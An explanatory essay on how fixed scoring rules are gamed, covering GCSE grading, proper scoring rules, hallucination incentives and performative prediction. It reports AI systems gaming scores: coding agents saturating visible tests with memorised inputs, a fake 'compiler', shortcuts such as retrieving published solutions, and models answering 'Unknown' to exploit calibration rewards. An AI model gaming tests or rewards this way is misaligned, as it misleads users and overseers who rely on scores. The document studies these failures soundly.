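# Fixed and Evolving Evaluation Criteria for Learning Agents, and How Fixed Scoring Rules Are Gamed

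## What it means for an evaluation criterion to be fixed

An evaluation criterion is whatever turns an agent's behaviour or reports into a score. A criterion is fixed, or stationary, when it does not change in response to what the agent does or learns. It is evolving when someone revises it while the agent is still being trained or evaluated. Fixed criteria make scores comparable across years or training runs. They also give the agent an unchanging target, and an agent that learns well may find ways to meet it that nobody wanted.

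The GCSE exams that most pupils in England sit at about sixteen have all the parts of an evaluation. The pupil is the agent. The evaluator, meaning the person or institution that chooses the criterion and wants it to serve a purpose, is the exam board together with Ofqual, the exams regulator. The true objective is what the evaluator cares about, which in a maths exam is how much maths the pupil knows and can do. Nobody can observe this directly, so the pupil answers a paper and an examiner, the grader, marks it. The mark is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the true objective but can change without it. Learning the maths improves both, while copying from a neighbour improves only the mark. Copying is therefore gaming, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem in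 AI with nearly the same example, a student who copies homework.

The AI counterpart is a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits software with little human help. Its user wants a program that works. Because such agents write more code than anyone can review, the user relies on unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result, and the share of tests passed becomes the score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between this score and what the user wants. Each of its 30 tasks has a written specification, a visible test suite that the agent can run while it works, and a held-out suite that it never sees. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately. The held-out tests use queries that do both at once, which the specification already requires. *SpecBench* subtracts the held-out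 pass rate from the visible pass rate, and the difference should be zero for a program that meets the specification.

Every model could saturate the visible test suite on every task. Held-out results were much worse, especially on larger tasks. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. A gap also appears when an agent builds each feature properly but fails to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some of the gap is due to inability. For the user, the test report is equally misleading in either case.

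### How a score shapes a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the training method that depends most on the score. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward; the environment changes and the cycle repeats. Over many trials, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favour actions that tended to lead to high reward. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward over the long run, so a good policy may give up reward now for more later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Developers now train large language models this way too, after a first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts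 of text. For a language model, the action is a piece of writing or code, and the reward may come from a test suite or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate the output.

The true objective enters this procedure only through the reward. The best-known illustration is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In reinforcement learning, this kind of gaming is called reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same scoring rule would probably not have caused this problem on a course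 without a lagoon. Judging a reward function therefore requires looking at the environment in which the agent will pursue it.

An agent rewarded only for winning often has nothing to learn from, because it almost never wins. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is so rare that developers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

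### Four things that can stay fixed

Saying that a criterion "stayed the same" is ambiguous, because a criterion has several parts and an evaluator can change one without changing the others.

| Part of the criterion | GCSE maths exam | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that computes the score | Adding up marks, then converting the total to a grade | Share of tests passed |
| Tasks or questions | This year's paper | "Build a database to this specification" |
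| Grader | Examiners with a mark scheme | The test suite |
| Standard of what counts as good | The quality of work that deserves a given grade | Software that does what its user needs |

Evaluators change the questions more often than any other part of an evaluation. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard test, for language models, always scores an answer by comparing it with a known correct one. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months, before models can pick up too many of the answers from the internet. *ForecastBench* (2024) similarly keeps its scoring rule while changing its questions, which ask for the probability *f* of a future event. Once the outcome *o* is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it computes the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where lower is better. This is a proper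 scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. Each fortnightly round has about 500 questions and uses the same formula.

New questions make a criterion an evolving one only if they are chosen in response to how the agents perform. Questions released on a timetable, regardless of how well the forecasters do, don't meet this condition. LiveBench's question set does, because its maintainers choose which tasks to replace partly by which ones are easiest for current models.

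An evaluator can also change only the formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The fix they discuss keeps the same blocks and goal but adds two conditions to the formula. The red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

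Evaluators sometimes change a scoring formula to make it fairer, not to prevent gaming. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines an adjusted Brier score that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back a reference average. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.06 on questions of difficulty 0.05, and another scores 0.20 on questions of difficulty 0.25, with an average difficulty of 0.15. The plain Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher. The adjusted scores are 0.16 and 0.10, so the ranking reverses even though the forecasts and events are the same.

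SpecBench scores the same program on two test suites, using the same specification and pass-rate formula. Only the grader changes, but a program can score close to 100 percent on one suite and far lower on the other.

The standard can also change while everything else stays the same, as in the case of the boat in the lagoon. If the game is meant to test whether a training algorithm can raise a given number, it does not matter whether the agent used a loophole, as Krakovna and colleagues note of such benchmarks. But if the game is meant to produce an agent that races, the same run with the same score is a failure.

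GCSEs keep the standard fixed while the questions and grade boundaries change each year. No one can tell how hard a new paper is until pupils have taken it, so exam boards set new boundaries every summer, higher after an easy paper and lower after a hard one. According to the official guidance, *GCSE and A level grading*, they first use data on this year's and earlier pupils to find likely boundaries. Senior examiners then compare scripts at those marks with scripts at the previous year's boundaries for the same grades.

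Some teachers worried that this process would miss real improvement, because a rise in marks might be mistaken for the effect of an easier paper. Ofqual's *An overview of the National Reference Test* (2017) describes the remedy, a second test that a national sample of pupils takes, with questions that stay largely the same from year to year. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) reports that the share of pupils whom the maths test would put at grade 7 or above rose from 19.9 percent in 2017 to 23.9 percent in 2026. Ofqual told exam boards to take this into account, and the upper grade boundaries were lower than they otherwise would have been. Ofqual could keep the standard the same because it had results from fixed questions to correct the changing formula.

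Ofqual was slow to act on the figures, but it had some reason to be. Results typically dip when a new exam comes in and then recover, a pattern known as the sawtooth effect, and 2017 was the first year of the current GCSEs. Part of any early rise could have come from pupils and teachers getting used to the exam. Replacing any criterion can shift scores in this way, even if ability hasn't changed.

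### Known and hidden criteria

Whether a criterion is fixed does not determine whether the agent knows what it is. SpecBench's two suites are both fixed, but the agent can see only one. GCSE papers change every year and are secret until the day of the exam, although the syllabus is public. The National Reference Test is fixed, and Ofqual keeps its questions confidential because it will reuse most of them.

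An agent may also know only part of a criterion. The SpecBench agents know from the specification that users will combine features, so they know the standard but not the grader. An agent can learn a hidden criterion from its scores, as the CoastRunners agent did when it found the targets in the lagoon by trial and error. Secrecy therefore protects a criterion best when the agent gets little feedback. The National Reference Test gives none, since neither pupils nor schools receive results.

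People may not try on a test with no consequences. Pupils in 2026 reported less effort on the test than pupils in 2017 and cared less about how they did. In English, the share at grade 4 or above fell from 69.9 to 66.1 percent over the same period. Ofqual estimated that lower motivation might explain part of that fall but was not the main cause. It did not adjust the English grades, because it did not yet see a sustained trend.

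### Goodhart's law

The general worry about fixed proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about auditing British universities.

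Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four routes, and Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with basketball:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses large errors, as when a team recruits on height alone and misses the best player.
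- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds, and the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but acting on the one does not move the other, as a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will discover.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the evaluator's choice of proxy, as when a hopeful player lies about height.

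The regressional route is the mildest. The proxy can be modelled as *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the true value and *E* is an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances σ²_G and σ²_E. A candidate who scores *m* then has an expected true value of *m* × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_E), which is half the score when the variances are equal. Scores are therefore farther from zero than the expected true values, but a candidate with a higher score still has a higher expected true value, and the evaluator can correct for the exaggeration.

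This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Searching hard among many options with a proxy that is occasionally very wrong is enough to cause this, even if no one cheats.

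*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind in this classification is not something the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. The second objection seems right for learning agents. Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" both for agents that had other goals from the start and for agents that merely respond to an incentive the evaluator created. Their example of the second kind is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The CoastRunners boat is also of the second kind, because it had no prior goal to conceal, only the reward its designers gave it. The remedies for this may differ from the remedies for deceit.

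The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent in training grows more capable. In its own work on coding agents, the team still based the reward on test suites, but it added a filter to remove tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and a monitor to detect shortcuts such as retrieving the published solution. Across three sets of programming problems, the share that agents passed by such shortcuts fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The team changed the pool of tasks and the grader together, so these results do not show how much each change contributed. Its standard, that software should do what its user intends, stayed the same. The claim that nothing fixed can last is therefore too coarse. It leaves open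 which of the four parts of a criterion (formula, questions, grader, standard) can stay fixed while an agent optimises against it, and under what conditions.

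## When a fixed scoring rule rewards honest reports

Of the four parts of a criterion, the formula has the strongest case for staying fixed, especially when the agent's job is to state a probability. A weather service can't check whether a forecaster's stated chance of rain matches the forecaster's real opinion, but it can reward honesty by using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace such formulas back to meteorologists in the 1950s. Forecasting platforms and AI developers use them today.

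### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a function *S*(*F*, *y*) that turns a forecast *F* and an outcome *y* into a score, where higher is better. For a yes-or-no event, *F* is the stated probability *f*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster doesn't know *y* in advance, so she can only compare reports by their expected scores, calculated from her own belief. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than her real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Only a strictly proper rule gives her a reason to be honest, since a rule that gives every report ten points is also proper.

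The Brier score, (*f* − *y*)², is a loss, so its negative is a score of this kind. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports *f*, her expected Brier loss is 0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*². The table compares this with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she reported for the actual outcome, and the absolute error, |*f* − *y*|.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected absolute error |
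|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic losses, she minimizes her expected loss by reporting 0.7. For any belief *p* and report *f*, the expected Brier loss equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from her uncertainty about the event and does not depend on her report. The second is the loss added by misreporting, which is zero only when *f* = *p*.

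Absolute error rewards exaggeration. Her expected error is 0.7 − 0.4*f*, which is lowest when she claims to be certain. This problem is easy to overlook. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests discouraging overconfidence in language models by subtracting the absolute difference between the model's confidence and 1 if its answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. This penalty is smallest when confidence matches correctness exactly, but a model that is only 70 percent sure of its answer can't ensure that match, and it would reduce its expected penalty by raising its confidence to 100 percent.

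Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models on ordinary text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, unlike the Brier loss, which cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic loss, which later forecasts cannot offset.

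### Why proper rules correspond to convex functions

A geometric fact explains which rules are proper. Suppose *G*(*p*) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability *p*. For the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), a bowl-shaped curve that is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. A report of 1 scores 0 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score rises along a straight line from −1 at *p* = 0 to 0 at *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.7, the line is at −0.30 and the curve is at −0.21, so a forecaster with that belief loses 0.09 on average by claiming certainty.

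Every report has a line like this, which meets the curve where the report is honest. The rule is proper if none of these lines rises above the curve, and a curve with this property is convex. Absolute error is not proper because its lines cross its curve. At *p* = 0.7, an honest report earns −0.42, but the line for a report of 1 is higher, at −0.30.

John McCarthy described this connection in 1956 and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Oesterheld and colleagues state the general version, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007 and which covers any finite number of outcomes. A rule is proper if and only if the expected score of report *p* under belief *q* can be written as

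*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*) · (*q* − *p*),

where *G* is convex and *g* is its slope (or, at a corner, one of its possible slopes). It is strictly proper if and only if *G* is strictly convex, meaning that the curve has no straight stretches. The theorem gives evaluators a great deal of choice, since they can draw any strictly convex curve and read off a strictly proper rule. A steeper bend at low probabilities, for instance, makes errors about rare events more expensive.

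Because of convexity, the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for gathering information as well as for reporting honestly. Suppose checking a satellite image would move her forecast from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Her expected Brier loss is 0.21 if she doesn't check the image and 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, if she does.

### What the guarantee assumes

The Brier score can stay the same in a changing world because a forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes, whatever that belief is. If the climate shifts or she gets better instruments, her belief changes and her best report changes with it. Unlike the CoastRunners reward, which worked only on a course without a lagoon, the Brier score doesn't depend on assumptions about which events are likely.

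The claim that a fixed scoring rule rewards honest reports assumes that the outcome becomes known while the forecaster still cares about the score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company. The question could resolve "yes" and bring points at any time, but it could resolve "no" only years later, and the forecaster commented, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then" (Foretell was the platform). As a result, the honest probability was no longer the best one to enter.

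The forecaster must also be unable to affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). A published forecast of a bank run violates the assumption because it may help cause the run.

Finally, the forecaster must care only about getting the highest expected score. Ordinary platform rules can break this condition. If forecasters choose their own questions and the platform ranks them by average Brier loss, someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability is between 10 and 90 percent, because her expected loss on it would be above her average even if she knew the exact probability. Each report she makes is honest, but the evaluator gets no forecasts from her on the uncertain questions. Ranking forecasters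 against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on the platform Metaculus commented on at most 21 percent of their questions, and they suspect that competition is part of the reason.

A small addition can also make a proper formula improper. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier loss over the life of a question, which ended when the answer became known. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10 percent chance of happening in the next two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and then resolves as "no". A forecaster reports *f* for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected loss is therefore

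0.1(1 − *f*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *f*²,

which is lowest at about *f* = 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10 percent does best by saying 74 percent. Dividing by the scheduled 52 weeks in both cases would make 10 percent the best report again.

### Prizes for the top places

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to those who finish near the top, so contestants maximise their chance of a high rank instead of their expected score. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the other believes 0.9 and reports it. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.8. Her best report is therefore dishonest, even if the organiser uses the Brier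 score or any other strictly proper rule.

Contestants do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. He described building one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

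Sempere and Lawsen estimated how much a forecaster could gain by misreporting, using a simulated tournament with five questions and about 30 players. One player knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer. This player finished in the top three in 13.46 percent of runs when it reported honestly, 16.2 percent when it distorted one forecast, and 17.3 percent when it distorted two. With 5,000 runs for each strategy, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although picking the best of many distortions somewhat overstates the gain. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably once a tournament had about ten questions.

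*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) analyses a contest in which one forecaster is much better than the rest. She will probably win, so her main risk is bad luck. She reduces that risk by moving her forecasts towards everyone else's rather than exaggerating them, even when the contest has many events. Contestants are close to honest when two rivals each think they could win but are uncertain enough about the result.

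Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a contest's winner from the forecasts and outcomes can make honesty strictly the best strategy for every possible belief. They reason that a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some lies must do as well as the truth.

Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on her proper score. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5 percent chance if she is honest and about 49.4 percent if she reports 0.95. The lottery therefore rewards honesty, but it barely favours the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reports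 is better at picking the more accurate of two people from a single event. Running a separate lottery for each of many independent events, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, makes the best forecaster almost certain to win given enough events.

An organiser that only wants a good combined forecast may not mind some exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters report strategically than when they report honestly. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. That seems a good reply where the organiser can choose its method, but it means that the harm from dishonesty depends on how the forecasts are used.

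### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", without asking for a probability. A student who is 30 percent sure expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from leaving the question blank. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the student expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, so leaving the question blank is better.

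Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

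Some false statements originate earlier, when a model is trained on text with the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule that encourages honest probabilities about what comes next. If the model has never seen someone's birthday, it does best by spreading its probability over many dates. But when it writes a sentence, it has to pick one date, and it will usually be wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts like this. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only on that text should invent at least about 20 percent of the birthdays it is asked for. Having honest probabilities for each possible sentence doesn't give a model the habit of asserting only what it knows. Later training is supposed to instil that habit, but right-or-wrong benchmarks favour models that lack it.

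Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalizes errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. Some human exams, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, have long deducted marks for errors.

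A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions. In a second condition, it produced two independent answers to each question and abstained if they disagreed. This check reduced errors, but it also lowered all four models' accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who cared about accuracy rankings would have rejected the check. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for errors and the graders applied it, the same check improved all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

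Stating the penalty also helped. With a one-point deduction for each error and no consistency check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was unstated and 0.18 when it was stated. The other three models improved too. But without the check, all four models were still badly overconfident at stated penalties of 3 and 9. Their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering.

The proposal's weak point is the choice of threshold. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the capacity of a lift, and users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. A single threshold also shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it.

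### Training language models on proper scores

Asking the model to state its confidence provides more information, and developers can reward that confidence with a proper score. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this reward gives models the same incentive to guess as benchmarks do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 1 point for a right answer but subtracts the Brier loss of the stated confidence. With confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong answer earns −*q*².

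If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1 percent. On mathematics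 problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. The new models also learned to write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but asking the correctness-trained model to do the same only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to judge the answers had an error of 0.07, so a developer who ran two models could get most of the benefit without changing the reward. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the average error was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 with the Brier term. The rise to 0.46 supports the argument that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence. An error of 0.21 is still large, and a proper score doesn't guarantee that honesty learned on one kind of question will carry over to another.

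The reward needs a separate point for correctness, even though the Brier score already rewards honesty, because the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. The model is forecasting whether its own answer is right, so it can get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that models learn to do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with various rewards, on data that included a question set similar to that of Damani and colleagues, and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

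| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier loss, no point for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

We can predict this pattern from the expected reward. If the Brier loss is weighted by *k*, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model gains by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence. With the logarithmic loss, the threshold is about 0.65, and accuracy fell further. If *k* is 1 or below, the model never gains by giving up.

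Some of the models trained on the faulty rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Whether this is gaming depends on the standard. A user who wants answers only when the model is more than 50 percent sure might welcome some of these replies, and a penalty of 1 for errors would also encourage them. But on one set of difficult mathematics problems, the reward with *k* = 2 reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though the model trained on correctness alone had solved about half of the easier problems. On another mathematics set, the same reward did no noticeable harm. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when the exploit appears.

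They also prove that error penalties and proper scores are closely related. An evaluator could give the model the same question in many tests, each with a different threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A stated confidence of 0.7 counts as answering in every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstaining in the rest. Under any weighted average of these tests' rewards, the model can do no better than to choose its best answer and state its honest confidence. If the weight on threshold *t* is 2(1 − *t*), the average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. An evaluator who doesn't know which threshold suits each user can therefore average over thresholds, giving more weight to those they consider more important.

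A proper reward can also be used to train a model that assigns probabilities to listed options. In *SanSi* (2026), the model samples an option, and its reward is reduced by the probability it gave that option. On average, this adjusts the probabilities to lower the Brier loss, whereas a plain 1-or-0 reward pushes all the probability onto one option. In each of three training runs, calibration error was 0.006 to 0.029 lower than with ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was slightly higher in one run and slightly lower in the other two. The advantage is modest, perhaps because the comparison was with supervised training rather than with a reward that encourages guessing.

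Rewards that all make honesty optimal can still produce different models, because training rarely reaches the optimum. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards, which differ in whether they penalize slight overconfidence more or less than slight underconfidence. Rewards that penalize overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models, across most of the models and question sets they tried. An evaluator who prefers underconfidence to overconfidence can therefore choose a formula that penalizes overconfidence more, and leave it fixed.

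## When the forecast changes the outcome

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run can help cause the run, because readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of inflation, crime and traffic can also change the probability of the events they describe. Perdomo and co-authors introduced the term "performative prediction" for such forecasts in 2020. When a forecaster has this kind of influence, a proper scoring rule may reward a false report.

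What counts as an honest report is less obvious here, because the forecaster's belief depends on what she reports. Oesterheld and colleagues write *f*(*p*) for the probability of the event after she reports *p*. They treat a report as honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that it is accurate once she has made it. Such a report is a fixed point, and there can be several. In their version of the bank example, 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points. The 10 percent report is accurate because it keeps readers calm, and the 90 percent report because it alarms them.

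### How a proper score rewards a false report

Suppose a report of *p* makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only fixed point, where the report equals the resulting probability, is 0.5. The expected Brier loss is 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*², which the table splits into two parts.

| Report | Probability after the report | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
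| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The only honest report gets the worst score. Claiming certainty worsens the forecaster's score by 0.04 through inaccuracy but improves it by 0.09 by making the event easier to predict. Readers get a false figure, and the event becomes more one-sided than it would have been after an honest forecast.

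The logarithmic score keeps the forecaster from reporting 0 or 1, but her highest-scoring reports are still about 0.83 and 0.17, which produce actual probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. If a report of *p* makes the probability 0.56 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 0.7. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is 0.77, which makes the probability 0.71. Her expected loss falls only from 0.210 to 0.207, but that is enough to make honesty suboptimal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence function *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

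### Choosing a better scoring rule

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule, so an evaluator might hope to find a rule that makes it negligible. Let *G*(*p*) again be the expected score of an honest forecaster when her report has no influence. With two outcomes, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*).

The left side is the error. On the right, *f*′ measures how strongly the event responds to the report. *G*′, the slope of the curve, measures how much she gains by moving the event's probability, and *G*″, its curvature, measures how much she loses by misreporting. For the Brier score, *G*′/*G*″ is *p* − 0.5, so errors grow as reports approach certainty.

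With an exponential curve, *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), the ratio is 1/*K* everywhere, so an evaluator can make it small by choosing a large *K*. With *K* = 60, the forecaster in the first example does best by reporting 0.525, and the real probability becomes 0.515. Oesterheld and colleagues use curves like this to prove that when there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, an evaluator can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps every optimal report as close as desired to the probability it produces.

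The rule is impractical because it makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With *K* = 60, the expected penalty for a given misreport is about 22,000 times as large when the probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A human expert would have millions of dollars at stake at two-thirds but very little at one-half, and an AI model trained this way might predict badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

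Under this rule, the forecaster can also still prefer one fixed point to another. In the bank example, a steep enough rising exponential curve would lead her to report about 90 percent, which would help cause the run. The mirror image of that curve would favour 10 percent. An evaluator who knows which outcome is harmful could choose the curve that favours the other, but the forecaster would still have a reason to steer the event.

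With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence function of a given strength. A forecaster with two outcomes can only move her report up or down a line, but a third outcome lets her move it along a contour of *G*, where the score for honest reports stays the same. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an influence function under which this misreport shifts the real probabilities towards a better score. The error their proof guarantees for every proper rule is small, about 0.013 times the strength of the influence when that influence is weak.

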